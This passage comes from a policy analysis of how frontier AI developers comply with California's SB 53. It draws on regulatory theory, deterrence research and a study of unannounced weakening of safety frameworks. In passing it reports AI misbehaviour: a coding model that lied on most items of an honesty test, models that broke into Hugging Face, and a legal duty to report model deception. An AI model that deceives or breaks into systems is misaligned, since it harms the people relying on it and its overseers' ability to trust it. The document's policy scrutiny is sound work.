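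In administrative implementation, people know what to do and accept it, so they succeed if they have the money and staff, and results are much the same everywhere. In political implementation, people also know what the policy requires, but some of them resist, and the more powerful side wins. Because the rules are clear, it is still fairly easy to see who is complying.

Experimental implementation involves little resistance but much uncertainty. Organisations try different things, and the programme varies from place to place. Symbolic implementation occurs when people fight over a policy with vague aims. The strongest local coalition then tends to determine what happens, and the loyalties of professional groups can be important.

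In *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait*, Garashi, Steinke and Schafheutle (2021) say that Matland meant ambiguity and conflict as matters of degree. They used his model to study rules for monitoring the side effects of medicines, and interviewed 56 people at regulators and drug companies. In Kuwait, all five staff at the national monitoring centre said the policy was clear, while many of the company employees said it was not. The researchers found less ambiguity overall in Jordan and Oman, and attributed this partly to training, guidance from decision-makers and the early involvement of the people who had to apply the rules.

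The interviews measured perceptions rather than compliance. A contact at each national drug authority sent the invitations, which may have discouraged critics from taking part. Still, the Kuwaiti result is a reason not to let officials judge how clear their own rules are. It also suggests that officials can make a law clearer after it passes without changing its text.

Hill and Hupe ask how easy it is to classify a whole policy as one of Matland's four types. For SB 53, it makes more sense to classify each duty separately.

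Posting a framework is mostly administrative, since the duty is clear and large developers were already publishing them. The law is less clear about whether it covers borderline companies. Curl (2025) points out in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that a company that fine-tunes someone else's open model may have to count the computing used to train the original, which the original developer may not have disclosed. On that reading, Airbnb might technically qualify as a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

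The duty to follow the framework is harder to classify, because the developer decides how ambiguous that duty will be. Suppose a test would delay a valuable launch. If the framework requires that specific test for every model, the duty is clear and the conflict is high, so the result depends on power, including whether the Attorney General can discover the breach and win in court. If the framework promises testing only "as appropriate", this becomes a case of symbolic implementation, and the outcome may depend on whether safety researchers or product managers have more influence inside the company.

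Incident reporting is a mixed case. The deadlines are exact, and three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. But a company may resist reporting a death that could lead to lawsuits, which would make this part of the duty political.

The duty to report a model's deception is closer to experimental implementation. The developer has to judge whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and it has less reason to resist because the reports are confidential. Matland's model predicts that reporting will vary with who makes the decision in each company. If a company reports nothing for a year, officials may be unable to tell whether it had no such incidents or read the definition very narrowly.

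### Edelman's account of symbolic compliance

Matland's model does not explain how a vague law acquires a settled meaning. The sociologist Lauren Edelman offered an explanation, based on how American employers responded to civil rights law, in her 1992 article "Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures". The podcast Talking About Organizations summarises the argument in *Organizations and Law* (2024), its guide to her work.

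The process starts with a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it didn't clearly define "discrimination". Employers couldn't be sure what they had to do, so personnel managers and lawyers recommended measures that an outsider could see, such as an equal-opportunity office or a grievance procedure.

Other employers then copied these measures. A procedure that had survived a legal challenge, or had never faced one, looked safe. Over time, responsible employers were expected to have such procedures, whether or not they reduced discrimination. Managers also began to treat legal questions as ordinary management problems, which Edelman called the "managerialization" of law.

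In the last step, an employer accused of discrimination points to its grievance procedure, and a court accepts the procedure as evidence of a reasonable effort to comply. Employers have then helped create the standard by which courts judge them. Edelman called this the "endogeneity" of law, meaning that the law's content comes partly from the organisations it regulates. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) follows the process from the professionals' first interpretations to the courts' deference. Nobody in this account has to act in bad faith, since the personnel manager may sincerely believe that the law requires the new procedure.

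The evidence is strongest for the spread of visible measures. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, examined personnel practices in 52 organisations using event-history analysis, which estimates what makes an event, such as the adoption of a new procedure, more likely at a given time. She found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of employees a threat to an employer's legitimacy, and linked this to the growth of due process at work.

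John Sutton, Frank Dobbin, John Meyer and Richard Scott studied nearly 300 American employers from 1955 to 1985 to see when they introduced disciplinary hearings and grievance procedures for non-union workers. Their results strongly supported an explanation that combined uncertainty about equal-employment law with the influence of personnel professionals. They tested it against rival explanations, including the employer's internal structure and its position in the labour market.

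Neither set of results shows that the new procedures were ineffective. Counting grievance procedures doesn't measure whether employers discriminated less, and some procedures may have helped employees a great deal. The evidence on courts is also mixed. Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger argued in a 1999 article that judges could come to treat grievance procedures as proof of reasonable effort, but judges sometimes rejected that defence and held the employer liable.

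### What this view predicts for AI frameworks

Edelman identified three features of a law that encourage symbolic responses: ambiguous terms, a focus on procedures, and weak enforcement. SB 53 has all three to some degree. Some of its key terms are open to argument, most of the duties concern documents and processes, and only the Attorney General can seek its modest penalties.

SB 53 may shorten the process Edelman describes. Civil rights law contained a standard that employers hadn't written, and their procedures took years to influence how courts applied it. Under SB 53, each developer writes its own standard from the start. The act also requires developers to describe how they use industry best practices, so what most companies do can become the benchmark for all of them. Curl expects something similar under another California law, which requires chatbot developers to take "reasonable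 measures" against sexual content in conversations with minors. If judges measure reasonableness by what most companies do, the law may bring the worst companies up to the norm but give the others little reason to go beyond it.

If the bottom-up view is right, we would expect frameworks to become more alike as lawyers and safety staff borrow from one another. Companies would replace precise promises with wording that leaves them more discretion, especially after coming close to breaking a promise. They would appoint more safety officers and committees and publish longer reports, but their decisions about whether to delay a valuable release would change much less. When outsiders allege a breach, as they have in disputes over the wording of OpenAI's frameworks, the company would defend its own reading, and officials would usually accept it.

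Similar-looking frameworks alone would be weak evidence for this view, because companies also copy methods that work and SB 53 requires them all to cover the same ten topics. Evidence that companies fell short of their promises when keeping them was expensive would support it more strongly.

### The top-down reply

Top-down scholars accept that officials and companies have discretion. Sabatier and Mazmanian thought tight control from above was impossible, but that lawmakers could keep behaviour "within acceptable bounds" over time if all six of their conditions for effective implementation held. Even Lipsky conceded that legislators and senior officials set the main dimensions of policy, such as who is eligible for a benefit and how much they receive. A developer can argue about whether a model's deception was serious enough to report, but it has much less room to dispute a 15-day deadline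 or how long it must keep the unredacted copy of its framework.

Sabatier also asked why local officials and interest groups would spend so much time and money trying to influence central government if its decisions mattered so little. The same question applies to the business groups that opposed SB 53. Legislators can also reduce the discretion they have given. If California required a minimum set of tests, or had an official approve each framework, companies would have fewer vague terms to interpret. On this reading, Edelman described what happens under one kind of statute, which legislators can replace if they dislike the result.

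This reply makes the two views hard to tell apart, because both predict weak substantive compliance when a law is vague and poorly enforced. If an Attorney General never sues, a top-down scholar would suspect a lack of staff to investigate, while Edelman's account suggests that the Attorney General might have accepted the companies' interpretation.

The most useful evidence would come from a dispute that arose after California had given the Attorney General enough money and technical staff. Suppose a developer released a valuable model without running a test that its framework, on an ordinary reading, required, and defended the omission with a much narrower reading. If the Attorney General enforced the ordinary reading and other developers began running the tests they had promised, the top-down view would gain support. If the Attorney General investigated properly and accepted the narrow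 reading, and other developers adopted it too, that would be strong evidence for Edelman's view.

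## The view that companies' motives decide compliance

Two developers can face the same statute, the same Attorney General and the same accepted reading of a vague promise, yet one will run an expensive safety test while the other skips it. Some scholars of regulation attribute this difference to the companies' motives for obeying the law. A company may fear a fine, want to keep the trust of its customers and neighbours, or believe that the rule is right. Legislators who misjudge these motives can waste effort, for example by raising fines on a company that cares mostly about its reputation.

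### Becker's deterrence model

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh the costs of a crime against its benefits. Applied to a company, his model predicts compliance when

p × F > G

where p is the chance of having to pay a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. The left-hand side is the expected penalty.

Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003) write in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* that this reasoning became the traditional way to think about business regulation. In this view, companies are "amoral calculators" that reduce pollution only when the law requires it and they think officials might catch and punish them. Some evidence supports this model. One American study found that companies invested more in pollution control when the Environmental Protection Agency had a larger enforcement budget.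 Another found that the United States penalized paper mills more often than Canada did, and that American mills complied better with limits on organic pollution.

### SB 53's fines as a deterrent

A developer at SB 53's annual revenue threshold of $500 million takes in about $1.37 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or about 0.7 days of revenue, and a 10% chance of paying it has an expected cost of $100,000.

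Suppose the developer's framework promises a test that would delay a new product by a week, and the product would bring in a tenth of the company's revenue. The delay would cost up to $960,000 in sales, although some customers would buy later. A company that cared only about money would skip the test. Hiring more investigators would have a limited effect, because even if the maximum fine of $1 million were certain, it would barely exceed the lost sales. A court might also impose much less for a minor breach.

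The result depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If the developer skipped a daily test for a month and the court counted 30 violations, the maximum penalty would rise to $30 million, and a 10% chance of paying it would mean an expected penalty of $3 million. Complying would then cost the developer less than skipping the test. But a company with ten times the revenue would lose up to $9.6 million from the same one-week delay, so it would still gain by skipping the test.

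| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | One maximum fine equals | Thirty maximum fines equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.37 million | 17.5 hours of revenue | 22 days |
| $5 billion | $13.7 million | 1 hour 45 minutes | 2.2 days |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 10.5 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| $400 billion | $1.1 billion | 79 seconds | 39 minutes |

By contrast, the EU's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover is about 11 days of revenue however large the company is.

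An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, also costs a larger company more. If a court could suspend sales of the untested product, a developer with a 10% chance of receiving that order would prefer a one-week delay only if it expected the suspension to last more than ten weeks, whatever its revenue. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, injunctions appear only in the whistleblower provisions, but the act preserves remedies under other laws. California's suit against OpenAI relies on such laws and seeks injunctions and the surrender of profits, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

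Taking away profits does little by itself to deter violations. A company with a 10% chance of losing its gain still expects to keep 90% of it. At that chance, deterring a company that considers only expected profit takes a fine of more than ten times the gain, or more than nine times if the company must also hand over the gain.

### Duty and social approval

Companies follow many rules that they would break if fines were all that mattered. The economist Winston Harrington pointed out in 1988 that firms generally comply more than one would predict from the expected penalties.

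In *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Winter and May (2001) tested several explanations of Danish farmers' compliance with environmental rules on agriculture. They distinguished calculated motives, such as fear of a fine, from normative ones, such as a sense of duty, and social ones, such as wanting other people's approval. Normative and social motives influenced compliance as much as calculated ones. Awareness of the rules was also critical.

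Inspectors' behavior also affected compliance. Formal inspections increased it up to a point, but coercion could reduce it. Winter and May thought their results counted against the popular idea that flexible enforcement works better than applying rules strictly. Their earlier study of Danish municipalities, *Regulatory enforcement and compliance* (May and Winter, 1999), found that enforcement agencies' choices affected compliance more than individual inspectors' styles did.

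Ignorance of the rules could cause breaches at frontier developers as well as on Danish farms. A developer's lawyers know what SB 53 requires, but the law also binds the developer to its own framework, and an engineer preparing a release may not know what the developer promised in it. Training that engineer could prevent a breach that no fine would have deterred. The finding about motives is harder to apply to AI companies. A farmer usually makes the decision personally and lives among the people whose approval is at stake, whereas a release decision at an AI company may involve safety researchers, lawyers, product managers and investors with different motives.

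### Reputation and the licence to operate

Robert Kagan, Neil Gunningham and Dorothy Thornton studied large industrial companies, which are a closer comparison to AI developers. They examined 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the American states of Washington and Georgia, using about 70 interviews and the mills' pollution records from 1998 and 1999. The mills used similar technology, which made it easier to compare their conduct.

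Most mills polluted less than the law allowed. At the nine American and Canadian mills where the researchers could compare discharges with permits, discharges averaged 38% of the legal limit for organic pollution and 36% for suspended solids. The United States enforced its rules more harshly, and its mills were more exposed to private lawsuits, but they didn't consistently pollute less than mills elsewhere.

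*Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) reports that managers often explained their conduct by the need for acceptance by neighbours, activists and the wider public, which the paper calls a "social licence". One mill spent $13 million on odour control that no law required, and complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50. At another company, head-office staff said that management hadn't taken environmental issues seriously until Greenpeace activists climbed the corporate tower and hung a banner from it.

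Two mills in the same US state show how much this pressure can vary under the same laws. The cleaner one stood on a city waterfront, in view of office workers and several environmental groups. The dirtier one was the main employer in a small, isolated town, and its managers felt much less vulnerable to local opinion.

The researchers also concluded that management style had an independent influence on the mills' performance. They had sorted the mills into five types, from "Environmental Laggards" to "True Believers", before analysing the pollution data, so that the results wouldn't colour their judgement. However, companies that had been more profitable in the early 1990s tended to have more ambitious environmental management later, so the apparent effect of managers' attitudes may partly reflect what their companies could afford.

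The study doesn't show that law is unimportant. Regulation had helped to reduce pollution greatly over the preceding decades, and the researchers were explaining the differences that remained. They studied only 14 mills, and chose three of those for their good reputations, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of enforcement.

Companies' motives can't fully explain compliance. According to Environmental Protection Agency figures cited by Kagan and colleagues, 4.3% of 244 American pulp mills were in significant breach of clean water rules in 1998 and 1999, while 21% were in significant breach of clean air rules. Both figures cover the same mills, with the same owners and neighbours, so differences in the rules or in the cost of meeting them must account for much of the gap.

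The social licence was weaker when outsiders couldn't detect the harm, and when the harm came from making a product rather than from the product itself. Both limits matter for AI. Neighbours of a mill can smell sulphur, but outsiders can't tell when an AI company's staff skip a test on a model used only internally. Customers may never hear about it, and SB 53 keeps summaries of risk assessments for internally used models confidential.

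Economic pressure set another limit. Champion, an American paper company, spent $330 million on one mill and cut its chlorinated pollution far below what regulators eventually required. Pulp prices then fell, the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors, and Champion sold it in 1999. Gunningham and colleagues concluded that investors don't encourage very costly environmental measures that bring no profit unless regulation will make competitors spend similar amounts. A safety test that delays an AI model may also be very costly and bring no profit.

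### Responsive regulation

A regulator seldom knows in advance what will motivate a particular company to comply. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who had earlier proposed enforced self-regulation, therefore recommended that officials start with persuasion and escalate only if the company fails to cooperate. Their pyramid of sanctions rises from persuasion through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and then revoking the company's licence.

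The regulator learns about a company from how it responds as enforcement escalates. A company that wants to do the right thing will usually correct a problem once officials explain it, and explaining first avoids insulting it with an immediate fine. A calculating company will ignore the explanation but respond when the penalty becomes large enough. If a company ignores even large penalties, officials can stop the dangerous activity. Persuasion depends on the threat of these harsher measures, because a company that knows officials can't use them has less reason to listen.

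SB 53's enforcement pyramid has very few steps. The Attorney General can write to a developer and then sue it for a penalty, but cannot revoke a licence, because the act does not require one. A large company might therefore tolerate both the letter and the penalty. The European Commission has many more steps between a first conversation with a developer and the recall of its model.

The Danish results support only part of this theory. Coercion sometimes backfired on the farms, as Ayres and Braithwaite would expect, but formality helped up to a point, so an official who relied entirely on friendly persuasion might have done worse.

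### Whether sanctions deter companies

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) reviewed 265 studies of laws, inspections, punishments and other government measures against corporate offending. They calculated 25 average effects for different measures and kinds of study. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

Punishment alone had no consistent effect. The largest group of company-level results, ten correlations between punishment and offending, averaged 0.083 in the direction of deterrence, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.18, which is compatible with no effect or a modest one. Studies that combined different kinds of measures found a slightly stronger average correlation of 0.114 across six company-level results, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.22. Even if that relationship were entirely causal, it would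 account for only about 1.3% of the variation in offending.

Four of the same researchers repeated the analysis with 80 effects from 58 studies (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016, *What Works?*). They again found that only combined measures had a consistent, significant effect on both individuals and companies. They suggested that regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element could also help substantially, and linked their results to Braithwaite's approach.

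These reviews support responsive regulation less strongly than they first appear to. The confidence intervals for punishment alone and for combined measures overlap almost completely, so the 2014 figures don't show that a combination works better. Studies that measured several sanctions together also didn't necessarily test what happens when an official starts with persuasion and then escalates. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised the researchers for finding so many useful studies, but acknowledged that most of the tests had limits.

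The positive results may also be overstated, because experiments showed less deterrence than other studies in both categories where Simpson and colleagues could compare them. But the bias could run the other way, since officials often inspect and punish the worst offenders most, which can make sanctions look useless or even harmful in a simple correlation. Natural experiments in which governments raise fines offer a cleaner test. The reviews give reason to doubt that SB 53's capped fine will do much by itself, but it could still have some effect.

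### Motives in a race among a few companies

About five to eight companies fall under SB 53's heavier duties, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, which names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among them. An average drawn from hundreds of companies may predict very little about a group this small. One chief executive's change of mind could alter compliance in a sizeable share of the industry. The Attorney General may also bring so few cases that companies' lawyers will have to guess the chance of punishment because they can't learn it from experience.

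The companies' positions on the law are a poor guide to their motives. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but said that the requirements largely matched what it already did, so it could have supported the law out of principle or because of how little it would have to change. Brookings reports that OpenAI and Google didn't oppose the law, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI lobbied against it in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

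OpenAI may have learned from the break-in that the danger was greater than it had thought. It may also have wanted to repair its reputation. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, also pointed to a commercial motive, since expensive rules could protect established developers from smaller competitors. OpenAI had said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already accepted such costs and delays benefits if its rivals must accept them too. OpenAI's support for a stricter law would then be consistent with Becker's model.

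Other companies have resisted disclosure more directly. xAI sued in December 2025 to block a separate California law on disclosing training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that the data were trade secrets. This suggests that xAI will fight disclosures it considers commercially harmful, but it could still obey other laws while challenging this one.

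The race to release models increases what a developer gains by skipping a test. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that fears losing customers and investors to a faster rival has far more at stake than a $1 million fine.

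Penalties can still help in such a race by reassuring companies that would rather be careful. Suppose every developer would accept a two-week delay for testing if its rivals did the same, but none wants to wait alone. A credible threat of enforcement against any company that skips the test could keep them all testing. Regulation worked this way for paper mills that would not make costly investments alone. Under SB 53, this works only if the developers' frameworks make similar promises, because each developer has to follow only its own.

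A calculating developer can also lawfully weaken a promise and publish a justification instead of breaking it. If California raised the fine to $100 million, some developers might run more of the tests they had promised, while others might promise fewer tests. Concern for reputation could discourage developers from weakening their promises, since journalists and watchdog groups can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

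In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's framework with the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex and accused the company of omitting safeguards it had promised, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The model was part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding. OpenAI denied any violation and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Such an accusation can reduce trust in a company even if the Attorney General never sues, but a plausible dispute over wording probably limits the damage.

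The best way to tell these motives apart is to compare promises that outsiders can check with promises they can't. A developer concerned mainly with its reputation would likely take more care with published reports and outside evaluations than with tests on models it uses only internally. One that calculates penalties would likely neglect a promise when keeping it is expensive and the Attorney General is unlikely to discover the breach. If a developer delays a valuable release to run a test it could have skipped without outsiders noticing, duty is the more likely explanation. Illinois's auditors may eventually be able to find such cases.

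## What developers have published and done since the laws took effect

All five companies that Brookings names as subject to SB 53's heavier duties had a safety framework online when the act took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the public evidence on whether they have followed those frameworks comes from a watchdog group's complaints about a few model releases, and the companies dispute those complaints. Researchers know more about how developers have changed their commitments, because they can compare the old and new documents.

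### Promises before the law

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the major American developers promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks, though no law required them to. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how xAI published a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version that August, six months after its own deadline. The new version ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

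Gallagher works for the Midas Project, which has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and chose this case to argue that self-regulation fails. Still, the case shows that a precise number in a voluntary framework did not prevent a release.

Most frameworks contained few promises that precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have improved a good deal by copying their competitors.

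All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

The benchmark was demanding, and three of the people who applied it had helped write the proposal it was based on. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be more or less than what they do. But a thin framework gives the Attorney General little to enforce, and a developer could score 8% on this scale and still comply fully with SB 53.

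### Who has published a framework

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of the same twelve developers' frameworks up to September 2026. The table takes its dates for seven of the largest developers from that collection. Microsoft and OpenAI each have a document called the "Frontier Governance Framework", but the two are unrelated.

| Developer | In place on 1 January 2026 | Published since |
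|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025); Frontier Compliance Framework (19 December 2025) | Scaling policy 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July); compliance framework 1.1, 1.2 and 2 (March to July) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (28 May) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (17 April) |
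| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (February 2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (7 April) |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Revised version (February) |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (30 December 2025) | Revised version (30 June) |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | Nothing in the collection |

This is good but not conclusive evidence of formal compliance, because several of these documents are older than the act and may not cover all ten of its topics. A framework from February 2025, for example, might omit the risks of using a model inside the company.

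xAI's June revision raises a more definite question. Zhu counted 44 material changes in the new version but found no changelog, announcement or other explanation from xAI that could serve as the justification SB 53 requires. Zhu doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law. The act leaves "material modification" undefined, and xAI may have published an explanation that the search missed. But if there was none, and if xAI is a large frontier developer, this looks like a failure of formal compliance.

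One of the 44 changes removed the numerical limit on MASK scores. xAI had kept that limit in its December framework, so it may have been legally binding for six months. The new text refers instead to acceptance criteria for each risk with a "margin of security". Outsiders mostly can't check whether xAI meets these criteria, as they could with the numerical limit. The new wording resembles the EU Code's approach, so xAI may have been adapting to European rules.

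### Separate voluntary and legal documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain a voluntary safety policy and a separate framework for legal purposes. This separation lets a company reduce its legal risk under SB 53 by keeping its most demanding promises out of its legal framework.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework 13 days before the act took effect. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy tied specific dangerous capabilities to specific safeguards and required a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework is much thinner and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor would therefore probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

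Version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy described independent validation of the company's risk assessments, audits of a sample of its security controls, and tests by outside experts. Zhu found that these commitments were missing from version 3.0. The closest equivalent was in the compliance framework, where Anthropic wrote that it regularly tested its controls and had them independently reviewed. The Attorney General can enforce this new promise more easily than the old ones, but it requires much less.

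Anthropic has revised its compliance framework three times and included a changelog, which goes a little beyond what SB 53 requires. In March 2026, for example, it revised the risk tiers in all four of the framework's risk categories. But it has removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosts the framework, so readers can't compare the changelog with the texts it describes.

OpenAI took longer to publish a separate framework for legal compliance. The Preparedness Framework is the only OpenAI framework in Zhu's collection for the first five months of 2026, and OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project that February was about its wording. OpenAI then published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identified as both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation"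 of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the newer document differ in ways that make it difficult to call either one stricter:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own safety policy | Framework for SB 53; public summary for the EU Code |
| Severity of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
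| Main risk areas | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, except for harmful manipulation, which has none |
| Response to the highest cyber level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "Appropriate" safeguards; no deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

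OpenAI's SB 53 framework covers smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework does and includes loss of control as a full category. But its highest cyber tier has almost the same definition as "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework, and it leaves out the Preparedness Framework's halt to development. If OpenAI ignored that halt today, the Attorney General would have trouble showing that it had violated its SB 53 framework. The state might still have a case if OpenAI had made false public statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

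Companies have made their most demanding promises in the documents that carry less legal risk, as one would expect if they weigh penalties. A more innocent explanation is that a company subject to both California and EU law needs one document that uses the legal definitions, and may want another where it can try out stricter ideas without its lawyers objecting to every precise sentence. The dates and texts fit both explanations.

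### How developers change their promises

When a developer revises its framework, it usually publishes some account of the changes. Zhu examined how much a reader would learn from that account alone. The study's collection contains 43 framework files and nine related documents. Companies replaced nine of the framework files without changing the version number. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven developers.

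For each revision, Zhu compared the commitments in the old and new versions and recorded which were unchanged, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document, or new. A change counted as "material" if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't.

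Zhu then checked each material change against the company's changelog or announcement. If the company had identified the change and its direction, Zhu called it announced. If the company had named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without making the direction or substance clear, the change was partially announced. A change that the account didn't identify even in this general way was silent. These categories give two versions of the silent revision rate:

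strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its scaling policy when it moved from version 2.2 to 3.0. It announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts every change that was not fully announced, is 67% (58 of 86). The lenient rate, which counts only changes that were not announced at all, is 31% (27 of 86).

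Companies published accounts of eight of the revisions. Across those eight, 252 of 392 material changes (64%; 95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) were silent under the strict measure, and 30% (26% to 35%) were silent under the lenient measure. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

The revisions from 2026 varied widely:

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
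|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.0, February | 86 | 67% | 31% | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Microsoft, February | 21 | 86% | 62% | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Meta 2, April | 81 | 67% | 42% | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April | 27 | 48% | 11% | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, June | 44 | No account | No account | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver 2.0, July | 24 | 71% | 25% | 11 | 4 | 9 |

Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but changed this to at least every twelve. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it was adjusting the timing "to align with regulatory obligations", but didn't mention that the reviews could now be less frequent. SB 53 requires a review once a year, so the legal minimum may have given Microsoft a reason to review its framework less often.

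Meta was more open about a bigger change. It had promised not to release models that reached its "high" risk threshold, but it reported in its changelog that it would now deploy them with mitigations.

Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The revisions also added 173 new commitments, and with those included, the share is about 48% of all material changes. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in another respect. Without those mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%. The count doesn't measure whether the new commitments were worth as much as the old ones.

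Under the strict measure, companies made 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings silently. Under the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So there is little sign that companies left weakenings out of their accounts altogether more often than strengthenings, but they more often mentioned weakenings too vaguely for a reader to tell what had changed.

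A redline, which marks every edit to the old text, avoids much of this problem. Zhu examined one of Anthropic's redlined revisions and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the two written summaries left out or obscured two. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its scaling policy, but not for version 3.0, the one with the most changes.

Version 3.0 also removed Anthropic's general promise to pause when its safeguards fell behind its models, a change the company announced openly. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead over its competitors. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rule had created great pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the opposite conclusion could have forced a very costly slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic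 had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to restore the general promise to pause.

The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards, so developers' accounts didn't become clearer after the act began requiring them to publish a justification. But this comparison is a poor test of the act because the later group includes Anthropic's voluntary policy and a revision by Naver, a South Korean company that may fall outside the act. SB 53 also doesn't require a justification to list each change, so a silent revision isn't necessarily a breach.

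### How far to trust the coding

Zhu used Anthropic's Claude to code all 710 commitments, then personally reviewed 244 of them. A spot-check of 45 of the remaining 466 led to one correction. Claude also repeated the coding three times, and Zhu went back to the documents to re-examine the 249 commitments where a repeat disagreed with the existing codes.

This review lowered the strict rate slightly, from 67% to 64%, but lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The confidence interval of 26% to 35% doesn't reflect uncertainty about how to classify changes. The claim that companies fail to identify most changes clearly is therefore much more reliable than any precise estimate of how many they leave out entirely.

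Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material. On whether the company had announced a change, their agreement scores were 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. No person other than Zhu coded the documents independently, and Zhu had also written the rules and the hypothesis. All the model coders came from Anthropic, whose policy accounts for 165 of the 392 changes behind the silent revision rate. Excluding Anthropic lowers the share of material changes that weakened, removed or moved existing commitments from 75% to 67%, so the general pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic.

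### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

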